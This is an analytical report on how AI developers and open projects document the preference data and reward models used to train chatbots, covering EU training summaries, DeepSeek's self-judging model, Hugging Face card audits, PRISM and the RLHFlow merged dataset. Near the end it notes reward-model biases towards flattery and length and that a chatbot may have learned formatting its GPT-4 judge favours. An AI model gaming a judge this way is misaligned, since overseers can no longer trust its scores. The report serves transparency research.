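A company's total score in the index is a poor guide to its documentation of feedback data, because the five relevant indicators make up only a twentieth of the total. The scores by topic are more informative. Four indicators cover model behaviour policy: which behaviours the developer permits or prohibits, how it wants the model to respond, the default system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation), and whether users can see the model's intermediate reasoning.

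| Company | Model behaviour policy | Data acquisition |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 100% | 25% |
| Google | 75% | 33% |
| OpenAI | 75% | 8% |
| xAI | 75% | 0% |
| Average of all 13 companies | 67% | 31% |

These companies are much more willing to publish rules for their models than to describe the data they might use to train models to follow those rules. Of the twelve fields, they have begun to fill in the first, which covers purpose, but have left those on raters and guidelines almost empty. From a published rule on political questions, a reader could learn that a company prefers response A in the voting-age case, but not whether the raters applied the rule or whether the company trained on their choices.

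None of Chalkidis's ten questions is specifically about how often raters agreed, and none of the index's 100 indicators covers it. A developer could earn every point in the index without disclosing that its raters split three to two on the voting-age pair, or that it recorded their votes simply as a win for A.

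## What do the newest models' own documents say about feedback data?

The newest models in both audits date from 2025. Developers have released dozens of models since then, many with a public summary of their training data, a type of document that neither audit covered. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish this summary using a template from the European Commission. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, an online index from Trinity College Dublin, lists 80 summaries, plus 46 models that seem to need one but for which the lab found none.

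The index has no entry for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It has forms for several recent predecessors, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and the Gemini 3 Pro family. Meta has published forms for its Muse models but not for Llama. Moonshot's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen don't appear even among the missing forms, so the lab may not have assessed them. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) developed the lab's grading scale in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. Forms from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google get a C or C+ for transparency on that scale.

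### Where a preference pair goes on the European form

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers every stage of training, including alignment and fine-tuning. Three of its boxes could hold feedback data. The last column of the table below applies them to the invented company's 20,000 preference pairs.

| Box | What belongs there | The invented dataset |
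|---|---|---|
| 2.4 User data | Data from people's use of the developer's models and other products | 14,000 prompts from users of the chatbot |
| 2.5 Synthetic data | Output of other AI models, including "AI feedback through reinforcement learning" | 40,000 responses from three models |
| 2.6 Other sources | Among other things, "datasets labelled by humans commissioned by the provider" | The choices of sixty raters |

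The Commission wants developers to report each dataset only once, in the box that fits best, with an exception for synthetic data. The invented company could therefore enter its pairs as user data and the responses in them as synthetic data, without mentioning the raters.

Filtering could also go unreported. Developers don't have to list AI models that they use to clean or enrich data, and the section on data processing covers copyright and illegal content. If a developer had a model delete every pair on which raters seemed likely to disagree, it could complete the form correctly without disclosing the deletion.

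The size figures would not help either. Developers report the amount of text by ticking one of three ranges, and OpenAI and Anthropic both ticked the highest, more than ten trillion tokens (pieces of words). If the average preference pair ran to 1,000 tokens, the invented dataset would contain 20 million tokens, at most one part in 500,000 of such a total. Yet those pairs could strongly affect how the chatbot answers political questions.

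These gaps follow from the form's purpose. The Commission designed it largely for people with legal rights over the data, such as authors and internet users, and decided to protect "the precise manner in which providers curate the data and train their models". But a company can disclose more. One box invites developers to describe national, regional or demographic features of the data if they have that information, and most sections have space for extra comments. A company could list its raters' countries in one of these boxes and link to its guidelines in another.

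### OpenAI's vendors and professionals

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in the EU on 11 December 2025 and completed its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) the following summer. In box 2.6, it wrote that it and its vendors "create data" to make its models better at many kinds of work. Its one example is data about real-world knowledge work, which it created with "experienced professionals".

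Readers can learn nothing else from the form about the people who made data for GPT-5.2. OpenAI didn't name the vendors, mention guidelines, or give the number of workers, their countries or their pay. "Create data" could also mean writing example answers, so the entry doesn't establish that GPT-5.2 had raters.

OpenAI's answers about user data are confusing. It ticked "No" for data from users' interactions with the model and "Yes" for data from its other products, then named ChatGPT and Codex, its coding assistant. But people use both products to interact with OpenAI's models. OpenAI may have taken "the AI model" to mean GPT-5.2 itself, which had no public users before its release. Both answers could then be true, but someone who read only the "No" would wrongly conclude that OpenAI used no data from its users.

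OpenAI added that it "may use interactions to train our models", subject to privacy settings and opt-outs. A reader can't tell whether the interactions supplied prompts for raters, thumbs-up ratings or ordinary training text. The difference matters because users who supply prompts determine which questions the model is trained on, while users who rate answers also influence which answers it is trained to give.

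OpenAI listed GPT-5, its o-series reasoning models, the GPT-4 family, and unnamed internal and third-party models as sources of synthetic data. It wrote that the unnamed models might generate examples for purposes including safety and instruction following. AI feedback belongs under synthetic data, but OpenAI described only models that generate data, not models that judge it.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) barely differs from the summary for GPT-5.2, a model released nine months earlier. The entries on user data and vendors are identical apart from the model's name. Under synthetic data, OpenAI replaced the old list of its own models with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

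In a safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes the model as better aligned than its predecessor, with improvements ranging from the mix of pretraining data to "our grading during reinforcement learning". The overview doesn't specify who or what did the grading, or by what criteria.

OpenAI says the GPT-6 Astra form also applies to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", which might include GPT-6.2 Astra. But it used the same phrase on the GPT-5.2 form and still published separate forms for GPT-5.4 Nano and GPT-5.5.

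OpenAI is more careful about recording changes to its tests. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a dated change log. Six days after publication, OpenAI recorded that it had clarified which alignment tests it built after training and how another test related to training. Rater guidelines could have a similar log, with an entry for each change of wording.

### Anthropic confirms preference data but not their source

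Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" among the model's text data, and uses the same words for its image data. This is more than OpenAI disclosed, because it confirms that Opus 5 learned from recorded preferences, but it doesn't show whether those preferences came from people or models.

Box 2.6 is the obvious place to mention human raters, but Anthropic wrote there only that part of its data comes from "acquired physical texts". This could mean that nobody labelled data for Opus 5, or that Anthropic counted the labels under another heading, such as private datasets from third parties. The second explanation seems more likely, since Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 has a short section on crowd workers, which begins on page 10, as do the sections on training data and usage policy.

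Anthropic's earlier system card for Claude 4, from 2025, gives an idea of what such sections contain. As quoted in Stanford CRFM's report on the company, the card lists "data provided by data-labeling services and paid contractors" among the model's sources, along with data from Claude users who had "opted in to have their data used for training" and data that Anthropic generated internally. According to a separate passage, workers from outside platforms help through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing".

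Preference selection presumably means choosing between responses, so people were probably still judging Claude's answers in 2025. Chalkidis found it unclear whether recent Claude models used human judgements, perhaps because this passage describes work on Anthropic's models in general. Stanford CRFM also quote a statement that Anthropic gets human-generated data from "internal data generation teams" as well as outside vendors.

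Readers therefore know that staff, contractors and crowd workers were involved, but not how much each group contributed or to what. If staff judged most of the political pairs while crowd workers mainly tried to make the model misbehave, the crowd workers had little influence on the voting-age case. A table of judgements by group and topic would show this without identifying anyone.

Anthropic is more specific than OpenAI about user data. It may train on chats and coding sessions when a user submits feedback, for example with the thumbs buttons, reports a bug or otherwise gives permission. People who press a feedback button are probably not typical users. Someone annoyed that response A takes no side has more reason to press thumbs-down than a satisfied reader has to press thumbs-up. They also get no guidelines, so each uses their own idea of a good answer. The form does not specify whether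 Anthropic uses the thumbs rating as a judgement or only as permission to use the chat.

Anthropic also disclosed that it may use data from its employees' use of internal models. This matters for the documentation field on who supplied the prompts, because employees could skew the data much as InstructGPT's waiting list did. If Anthropic's employees ask mostly about code and research, their chats may have little effect on Claude's political answers, but the form gives no figures or topics.

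In the section on synthetic data, the Commission asks developers to name any publicly available models they used. Anthropic instead listed three types of model (speech-to-text, language and vision-language) and added that some of the data came from its own unreleased models. Outsiders can't tell from this which model's preferences Opus 5 might have picked up.

### One Google form for at least eight models

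Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) is the only one of the three companies' forms to mention human preferences explicitly. Google wrote that the data for later training included "human-preference data", repeating a phrase from the Gemini 3 Pro model card. It put this in the box for other relevant characteristics, where it could also have described the people who gave those preferences.

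The closest Google comes to describing them is in box 2.6, where it mentions datasets that it acquires or generates in its business operations, "or directly from its workforce". The workforce might mean engineers, contract raters or both, and they might be judging responses, writing example answers or doing something else.

Google wrote that it uses data from its products, "such as user chats with Gemini Apps", with users' consent where the law requires it. This is more definite than OpenAI's "may use", but a reader can't tell from either statement whether users' ratings trained a reward model.

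The form covers the whole Gemini 3 Pro family. Google names eight members, including an image generator, a model for live conversation and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and introduces the list with "such as", so there may be more. These models surely didn't all need the same feedback, because raters for an image generator compare pictures and the voting-age question requires judgements about text.

Combining the models also makes the entry on synthetic data hard to interpret. Google wrote that it generated the data with the publicly available Gemini 3 family. That makes sense for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which could have been trained on output from earlier models in the family, but not for the first Gemini 3 model, since no Gemini 3 model was publicly available before it. Google also said it might use internal models, but didn't describe them. For feedback data, a short entry for each model would be better,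 even if most entries were just "same as Gemini 3 Pro".

### DeepSeek's model is its own judge

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, disclosed little about people but a good deal about method. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that came out in April 2026. (DeepSeek has since released another, which *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) presents as a cheaper way to run long tasks.)

DeepSeek used automatic tests for tasks with answers that a program can check. For other tasks, it replaced the usual reward model with V4 itself, which evaluates its own answers using rubrics, or written criteria. Reinforcement learning then improves both its answers and its judging. According to the paper, this works better than the older approach while using "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations".

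Nobody could write a separate model card for DeepSeek's reward model, because it is the same network as the chatbot. The field for an AI judge is also harder to complete, because DeepSeek's judge changed throughout training. *Beyond Preferences* could identify its judge by a date, but a full record of DeepSeek's would have to include how well it judged at several stages. DeepSeek calls the scoring "highly robust" but doesn't support this with a rate of agreement between the model and people.

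The rubrics matter most, and the paper's account of this method doesn't include them. Suppose a rubric for the voting-age prompt gives one point for presenting the main arguments on both sides and another for answering the question directly. Response A gets one point and response B gets two. If a different rubric replaces the second point with one for avoiding political opinions, A scores higher. V4 could apply either rubric without error, so information about how well it judges wouldn't show which rubric DeepSeek chose.

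The paper doesn't give the number of human annotations or explain how they were "diverse", which might mean that they covered many tasks or came from many kinds of people. Even a small set could have had a substantial influence. If V4 generalised from a few hundred human judgements to a huge number of its own, each human judgement could have mattered more than one label among InstructGPT's hundreds of thousands of pairs. A small set would also be much easier to document in full, or to publish.

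There was one more step between the judgements and the finished model. DeepSeek trained specialist models for different subjects, then trained the final model to imitate more than ten of them. The quantity to minimise was

loss = w₁ × D(final model, specialist 1) + w₂ × D(final model, specialist 2) + …

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence and each w is the weight of one specialist. Suppose two specialists both influence the voting-age answer, and every answer resembles either A or B. One specialist gives A 80% of the time and the other 40%. With equal weights, the loss is smallest when the final model gives A about 62% of the time. If the first specialist has three times the weight of the second, the figure is 72%. Someone could change the chatbot's political manner in this way without touching a single label.

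DeepSeek explains that the final model learns from whichever specialist is relevant, such as the mathematics specialist for mathematics. Which specialist is relevant to a question about voting is less obvious, and the paper says only that the weights typically reflect each specialist's relative importance. Even this unusually technical account therefore leaves the field on use in training incomplete.

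In a separate model card for V4, DeepSeek (2026) says that its research team produced the question-and-answer pairs for later training, and that a small portion may be based on user input. This identifies the group responsible, but the team may have made or labelled the pairs "manually or automatically", so readers can't tell how many of the answers a model wrote. It is also unclear whether the same team wrote the rubrics.

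Companies that redistribute the model can't fill these gaps. NVIDIA's model card for DeepSeek-V4-Pro has fields for how DeepSeek collected and labelled the training data, and NVIDIA entered "Undisclosed" in both. That is better than a blank, but it omits the little DeepSeek disclosed about its research team.

### Do the constitution and the Model Spec fill the gap?

Anthropic and OpenAI are much more open about the behaviour they want. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 describes how Claude should act, explains the reasons and credits its main authors. OpenAI's Model Spec has a similar role, and in October 2026 OpenAI reorganised it around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. These documents fill in much of the purpose field, and Anthropic's list of authors fills in part of the next field, on who set that purpose.

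They reveal less about how the text becomes training data. Anthropic's 2026 announcement of the constitution says that Claude uses the document to produce synthetic training data, including rankings of possible responses. Claude's judgements of its own possible answers can therefore help train later versions, a method descended from the one in *Constitutional AI*. *Constitutional AI* gave the individual principles that its judge received in 2022 and the number of comparisons the judge made. But the 2026 announcement doesn't specify which passages Claude sees when it ranks responses, which version of Claude does the ranking or how many rankings Anthropic used.

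Anthropic's entry in Box 2.5 of the Opus 5 form doesn't mention rankings or the constitution, although both would have fit there.

A judge also has to interpret the constitution. Anthropic wants Claude to give balanced information on contested questions and generally not to volunteer opinions on them. That seems to favour response A. But the person in the voting-age example asked whether the age *should* be lowered, so it is debatable whether the opinion in response B counts as volunteered. A worked example in the rater guidelines or an AI judge's prompt might settle this. Without one, two judges could both follow the constitution and choose different responses.

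OpenAI described a more direct link between its text and its raters when it first published the Model Spec in May 2024, saying that it intended researchers and data labellers to use the document as guidelines. If they still do, the Model Spec is the closest thing to public rater guidelines that any of these four companies has. It probably doesn't include all the instructions raters receive, because they also need to know how to handle ties, factual claims they can't check and prompts they don't understand. In the InstructGPT project, the raters' working instructions put the researchers' own priorities in a different order.

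In the October revision, OpenAI also removed much of its detailed guidance on style, reasoning that more capable models need judgement in cases the instructions don't cover. This approach is sensible, but it leaves more of the decision to the people or models that grade the answers, so it is more important to publish the graders' instructions. None of the three European forms includes or links to current rater guidelines.

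### Four developers and the twelve fields

The table draws on the European forms, the Claude 4 passages, DeepSeek's two V4 documents, the constitution and the Model Spec. "Vague" marks an entry that mentions the subject but is too general to check, or that the developer doesn't connect with feedback data.

| Field | OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra) | Anthropic (Claude Opus 5) | Google (Gemini 3 Pro family) | DeepSeek (V4) |
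|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose | Stated in the Model Spec | Stated in the constitution | Nothing | Vague: tasks that are hard to check |
| 2. Who set it | Vague: the company | Main authors of the constitution | Nothing | Nothing on who wrote the rubrics |
| 3. Prompts | Vague: ChatGPT and Codex users | Vague: users who gave feedback or permission; employees | Vague: Gemini Apps users | Vague: research team, with a small portion possibly from users |
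| 4. Responses | Vague: earlier GPT models and others | Vague: types of model, some unreleased | Vague: Gemini 3 models and others | The models in training |
| 5. Raters | Vague: vendors and professionals | Vague: crowd workers and contractors, as of 2025 | Vague: "workforce" | Vague: "diverse human annotations" |
| 6. Guidelines | Vague: the Model Spec, as intended in 2024 | Nothing current | Nothing | Nothing |
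| 7. Judgement format | Nothing | Vague: preferences, including rankings by Claude | Vague: preferences | Vague: evaluation with rubrics |
| 8. Disagreement | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| 9. Filtering and aggregation | Vague: removal of personal information | Vague: removal of illegal content | Vague: safety and quality filters | Vague: anonymised user input |
| 10. AI judge and its principles | Vague: "grading" | Claude and the constitution; no version or prompt | Nothing | The model itself; no rubrics |
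| 11. Use in training | Vague: reinforcement learning | Vague: reinforcement learning | Vague: training after pretraining | Method described; no weights for the specialists |
| 12. Access and upkeep | Dated form, version 1 | Dated form, version 1 | Dated form, version 1 | Dated model card |

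## How fully are open preference datasets and reward models documented?

Anyone can download an open preference dataset and read the pairs in it, which outsiders cannot do with the data behind GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. But the file may record that response A beat response B in the voting-age case without showing who preferred A, or whether a person judged the pair at all. Readers have to find that in a paper or in the dataset card, the description page on the hosting site Hugging Face.

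### Counting cards on Hugging Face

The largest study of dataset cards, *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024), is already out of date. It covered all 24,065 datasets on Hugging Face in March 2023. Of these, 14,011 had a card, but 6,578 of the cards were empty, so only 30.9% of the datasets had any description. The described datasets accounted for 95% of downloads. By December 2025, the site hosted 570,802 datasets (*How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, 2026), about 24 times as many as in March 2023.

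Hugging Face suggests five sections for a dataset card. Yang and colleagues found that 86% of the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards had all five, compared with 7.9% of those that nobody had downloaded. They counted a section as complete if it had any content under the right heading. One of the card's 17 subsections covers the annotators along with the annotation process and tools, so the creator of a preference dataset could complete it with "Crowdworkers compared two answers". Five people who rated 150 of the cards gave 2.92 out of 5 for the description of the dataset but only 1.21 for the account of how the creators had processed it, which is where filtering would appear.

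Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025), in *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, looked more closely at who prepared the data. Their study, which first appeared at a 2023 conference, covers 25 popular datasets from each of four hosting sites. Of the 100 download pages, 95 described how people had already used the data, 39 described how the creators had sampled, cleaned or labelled it, and only 11 had any information about the people who did that work. All 11 were on Hugging Face, where tags on the dataset card give some indication of who these people were. Rondina and colleagues did not check papers, so a dataset documented thoroughly in a paper's appendix could still score badly.

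In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) found model cards for 32,111 of the 74,970 models on Hugging Face in October 2022. About 74% of the cards had a section on training, 17% had one on limitations and 15% had one on evaluation. Only a third of the training sections discussed the training data, so roughly a quarter of all the cards did.

Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment in which one of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Each card took about 40 minutes to write, and downloads then rose moderately compared with those of similar models. Cards are evidently quick to write when the information is public, but an outsider could not add the number of raters behind a reward model if its developer had never disclosed it.

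In the most recent large count, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face Models*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used software to turn the pages of 97,940 models, each with more than 100 downloads, into machine-readable inventories. The inventories listed datasets for 39% of the models and technical limitations for 17%. The 17% matches the 2022 figure, but the two studies chose and read the pages differently, so the match doesn't show that reporting of limitations stayed the same.

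Some of the other results probably reflect the software. It found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models, although Liang and colleagues had found many cards that described the task a model was for. Its results for descriptions are more informative, because they show that counting filled fields would have greatly overstated how much a reader could learn. Nearly every inventory had a description, but only 211 descriptions contained anything beyond placeholder text.

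None of these studies separates feedback data or reward models from other datasets and models. Their rates suggest what is normal on the site, but the rate for preference datasets could be higher or lower.

*TEDI* (Hutiri, Cimpoi and colleagues, 2025), which checked the documentation of 114 datasets that include human voices, offers a better way to grade individual releases. It separates a plain "yes" from a "yes" with evidence or justification. A creator who wrote that consent was voluntary got a plain "yes", while one who also printed the message sent to participants got a "yes" with evidence. For a preference dataset, "raters followed detailed guidelines" would get a plain "yes", and the creator would have to publish the guidelines to get a "yes" with evidence.

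### Missing and mistaken licences

*The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) audited 44 popular collections of fine-tuning data, containing 1,858 datasets. Five of the collections hold ranked responses, including Anthropic's 2022 helpful and harmless data and OpenAI's summary comparisons, but the audit gives no separate error rate for these five.

The audit mainly examined licences, which set out what others may do with the data. Hugging Face showed no licence for 69% of the datasets. The auditors reduced that to 31% by tracing each dataset back to its creators. Their findings matched Hugging Face's label in only 35% of cases. In about three quarters of the mismatches, a licence existed but Hugging Face didn't show it.

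A wrong licence can do more harm than a missing one. The auditors identified 432 datasets whose creators allowed only non-commercial or academic use. Hugging Face listed 122 of these as open to commercial use. People who uploaded data often seem to have mistaken a project's code licence for its data licence.

An undocumented AI judge can cause the same problem. At the time of the audit, OpenAI's terms prohibited using its models' output to develop competing models, so Mahari and colleagues treated data from those models as non-commercial. They noted a dispute, however, over whether the terms bind someone who only downloads the data. If a dataset card omits that GPT-4 chose the preferred responses, a developer reading its entry on access won't know that these terms might apply.

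### PRISM, field by field

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) shows how much one project can document. The project recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, and recorded 8,011 of their conversations with 21 language models. The release includes a data statement (labelled as such), codebooks that explain every variable, and a dataset card.

| Field | PRISM |
|---|---|
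| 1. Purpose | To study how preferences differ between people and cultures, especially on contested topics |
| 2. Who set it | Named researchers, who asked raters for their own views |
| 3. Prompts | Written by the raters in three kinds of conversation: unguided, about values, and about controversies |
| 4. Responses | 21 listed models, with their settings and an instruction to keep to 50 words |
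| 5. Raters | Recruitment, pay, hours and a detailed survey linked to each person's ratings |
| 6. Guidelines | Wording of the task; deliberately no definition of a good response |
| 7. Judgement format | Slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", stored as a score from 1 to 100 |
| 8. Disagreement | Individual scores kept, but raters scored responses to their own prompts |
| 9. Filtering and aggregation | Failed and slow responses dropped; a balanced subset offered beside the full data |
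| 10. AI judge and its principles | Does not apply |
| 11. Use in training | Does not apply to the original release, which came without a chatbot |
| 12. Access and upkeep | Data, code and codebooks public |

PRISM's rater records are unusually useful because they connect each score to a numbered profile, unlike Anthropic's early surveys, which were anonymous. Raters described their age, education, religion, values and much else, and could decline the demographic questions. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) later used these profiles for sortition (choosing a panel by lot so that it resembles the public) and studied how this changed a trained model. According to the paper, such detailed demographic data are rare in public preference datasets.

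The survey also shows why a developer should record both what raters want in general and what they choose. Participants rated how much they cared about qualities such as factual accuracy and creativity, and later explained why they had chosen a particular model's response. The two sets of answers correlated only weakly, though the topics or the design of the task may partly explain this.

PRISM is weakest on disagreement, even though disagreement is its subject. A researcher can compare the average scores that British and American participants gave a model. But because participants scored responses to prompts they wrote themselves, the design doesn't show whether two people would disagree about the same response. In the voting-age case, a supporter and an opponent might phrase the question differently and receive different answers, so their scores would reflect both the answers and their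 views.

Later users also need to know about the 50-word limit, which Kirk and colleagues imposed so that length would not influence the ratings and raters would tire less. But 50 words leave a chatbot little room to give the best arguments on each side, so a reward model trained on PRISM might undervalue response A in its usual, longer form.

None of this was very expensive. Participants earned £9 an hour and took 70 minutes on average, so paying all 1,500 came to about £15,750, excluding the recruitment site's fees and the researchers' time.

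Meta's Community Alignment dataset, introduced in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, shows that a large company can also document its raters. The paper explains that raters were to follow their own opinions rather than an outside standard. This largely clarifies their role, since Meta plainly wasn't asking them to apply company policy. Meta hired them through a labelling platform, which set the pay, but still published their countries, pay range and workload. Using a vendor therefore doesn't by itself prevent a company from describing its raters.

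### What "preferred" means in three other datasets

Other popular datasets require more care because "preferred" can mean different things. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) point out in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* that volunteers both wrote and ranked the responses in OpenAssistant. Bender and Friedman's questions about the speaker therefore apply to it unchanged. Models wrote the responses in UltraFeedback and in HelpSteer, NVIDIA's series of human-rated datasets.

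Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) explain in *RLHF Workflow* that people scored each response in the first HelpSteer dataset from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Anyone who wants preference pairs has to derive them from these scores. If response A gets 3 for helpfulness and 4 for correctness, while B gets 4 and 3, a developer who ranks by helpfulness will prefer B and one who ranks by correctness will prefer A. Both could truthfully write that people had labelled the data, even though they recorded opposite preferences.

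NVIDIA later added direct preferences in HelpSteer2-Preference, so users of the data no longer have to decide how to weigh the scores. HelpSteer3-Preference extended the series to more tasks and languages.

According to Dong and colleagues, UltraFeedback's creators took about 64,000 prompts from existing sources such as ShareGPT and TruthfulQA, had four models answer each one, and had GPT-4, rather than people, judge the responses for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. This short description covers the prompts, the responses and the judge better than most of the frontier developers' forms do. A full entry would also give the judge's prompt and the exact version of GPT-4, since OpenAI released several.

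Like Anthropic's three criteria, these four leave the voting-age case open, since B might win on instruction following and A on honesty.

### Does any open model come with open human preferences?

Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect them. He names HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference as the largest recent human datasets released for models.

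The releases above mostly support him. PRISM and Community Alignment include human judgements and detailed methods, but they were built for research rather than as the complete feedback data of a released chatbot. The non-profit institute Ai2 publishes the preference data behind its Tülu and Olmo models. But for Tülu 3 it relied on GPT-4o as the judge, so those pairs don't show what any group of people preferred.

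OpenAssistant is the most plausible exception to Lambert's claim. In 2023, it released chatbots together with the conversations and rankings its volunteers had produced. The claim is probably too strong if it covers every open model ever released, but it seems right if Lambert meant only current, competitive models, as he may have, given his emphasis on recent datasets.

### What happens when datasets merge

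Few open reward models are trained on a single dataset. Dong and colleagues combined ten in their RLHFlow project. Their table of sources documents the combination well, and the version below groups the three smallest datasets together.

| Source | Who judged | Pairs | Average length in tokens, preferred and rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | People | 115,396 | 82 and 74 |
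| Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) | Reddit users | 93,301 | 174 and 89 |
| HelpSteer | People | 37,131 | 116 and 89 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People | 26,874 | 70 and 75 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 340,025 | 280 and 211 |
| UltraInteract | GPT-4 | 161,927 | 397 and 417 |
| CodeUltraFeedback | GPT-3.5 | 50,156 | 428 and 401 |
| Three smaller datasets | GPT-4 | 24,155 | 289 and 348 |

People judged 272,702 of the 848,965 pairs (32%), and OpenAI's models judged the rest. Dong and colleagues disclose this and explain that human feedback is too expensive for most open projects. But they title their section on the reward model "Human Feedback Approximation", which would mislead someone who read only the heading into thinking that the model mostly approximates human judgments.

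The human-judged datasets supply 48% of the mixture's prompts. Their share of the pairs is different because a prompt with four responses can produce six pairs, while most of Anthropic's prompts produced one.

This arithmetic could decide what the reward model learns about the voting age. Suppose the question appears once in UltraFeedback and once in Anthropic's data. In UltraFeedback, two of the four responses are even-handed, like A, and two give a verdict, like B. Four of the six possible pairs then match an even-handed response with a verdict, and GPT-4 prefers the even-handed one each time. In Anthropic's data, a rater sees one such pair and prefers the verdict. The merged data contain four wins for even-handedness and one loss, so the best-fitting score gap is log(4/1), or about 1.39. If the two datasets had counted equally, the gap would be zero. Nobody chose to give GPT-4 four times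 the rater's influence, and readers couldn't discover this imbalance from a list of the ten datasets.

"People" also covers very different groups. Anthropic paid contractors to choose between responses. In SHP, a comment counts as preferred if more Reddit users favoured it, and Dong and colleagues kept only pairs in which one comment had more than twice the other's score. Nobody gave those voters guidelines for training a chatbot. SHP draws on the "changemyview" forum, where users might well reward a comment for taking a side. The merged reward model treats Reddit votes, contractors' choices and GPT-4's verdicts alike, as wins and losses on one scale.

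Even a careful merger of datasets loses some detail. Anthropic's paper gives counts for the three classes of model that wrote its responses, while Dong and colleagues, in *RLHF Workflow*, attribute the responses to a single early Claude model. They also omit that Anthropic's raters agreed with its researchers only about 63% of the time. Readers have to follow the references to find this information.

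Dong and colleagues then filtered out roughly 10% of the mixture, or around 94,000 pairs if the table counts what remained. They dropped samples that were meaningless or mislabelled and, where a dataset had scores, pairs whose scores were close. The rule against close scores could have discarded the voting-age pair. They published the filtering script as well as the data, so others can check which pairs it removes. No frontier developer discussed so far offers anything comparable for its newest models.

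### How GPT-4's choices became human labels

Documentation can quickly become less accurate after datasets are merged. *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling* (2025) uses a version of UltraFeedback that someone else had converted into pairs. It describes each record as a prompt, two responses and "a human preference label", but GPT-4 made those judgements. The mistake doesn't affect the paper's comparison of training methods much, but a reader who relied on the description would think that the dataset contained human judgements on 64,000 prompts.

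*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) is a step further removed from the original judgements, because it uses a reward model, UltraRM-13B, as the "ground truth" in its experiments. UltraRM's developers had trained it on UltraFeedback, Anthropic's data and other open datasets, so its scores are based partly on GPT-4's judgements. Using a reward model as the standard is a reasonable way to compare algorithms because it can score any number of new responses, but it can't show that people would like the winning algorithm's responses.

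*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), a study of how to assess and pay human annotators, replaces the original labels with the outputs of reward models. For PKU-SafeRLHF, one such model estimated the probability that each response would be preferred. The paper states this clearly, but if someone reused those probabilities under the dataset's original name, readers could easily mistake them for the original annotators' judgments.

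Mahari and colleagues saw the same problem in fine-tuning data generally, where the original sources are "often lost or not well known" after several rounds of repackaging. One remedy they propose is a data provenance card, a structured file that lists each dataset's sources, creators and licences. When two datasets merge, their files can be joined automatically. For feedback data, the file would need at least one more column, naming the judge of each pair. That column would have prevented the mistake about UltraFeedback if everyone who repackaged the data had kept it.

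### What open reward models disclose

Dong and colleagues disclose nearly everything technical that a model card should contain about the reward model itself. They give the loss function, the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the starting model. They also report accuracy on four parts of RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. The model scored the better response higher in 99% of ordinary chat pairs, 65% of difficult chat pairs, 88% of safety pairs and 86% of reasoning pairs.

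These results help in choosing between reward models, but they are broken down only by task. They don't compare raters by country, as the invented card did for Kenya and the United States. Such a comparison would hardly be possible with the ten source datasets, because most contain no human raters and the rest rarely include rater profiles like PRISM's.

A reward model can also inherit undocumented preferences from its starting model. Dong and colleagues began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained on feedback data, because it was the only suitable version available early in their project. Meta did not describe the raters for Llama 3 in any detail. Even perfect documentation of all ten datasets would therefore have left out the preferences from an eleventh source, which nobody outside Meta can inspect. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, another popular open reward model, is named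 after Google's Gemma 2, and Chalkidis found little about feedback data for Gemma either.

A reward model's card should also list its known biases. Besides the familiar biases towards length and flattery, *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) describes reward models that favour an agreeable tone or associate an irrelevant subject, such as food, with a good response. The paper adds that preference data are seldom labelled for such features, which makes the biases hard to find and correct.

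RLHFlow's table of sources shows that the preferred responses in the mixture are about 16% longer than the rejected ones, weighted by the number of pairs. In SHP they are nearly twice as long. Longer answers may be better, so this doesn't prove that the judges were biased, but a developer who read the table would know to test for length bias.

Dong and colleagues also used the reward model to judge new responses and trained the chatbot on the results. Its answers became more detailed, with more bullet points and bold text, and they considered this a key reason for its better results in head-to-head tests. GPT-4 is the judge in two of the chatbot tests they used, AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench, and it had also judged 62% of the training pairs. The chatbot may have improved, or it may have learned to use formatting that GPT-4 rates highly. Readers can suspect the second explanation only because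 the judge is disclosed for both the training labels and the tests.

NVIDIA's Nemotron reward models are easier to trace to human raters, because the company trained them on its HelpSteer datasets. A reader can look up what those raters did. The labelling field on NVIDIA's model cards would add little, because a single word such as "human" could complete it, and that word would also describe Anthropic's contractors, PRISM's participants and Reddit's voters.

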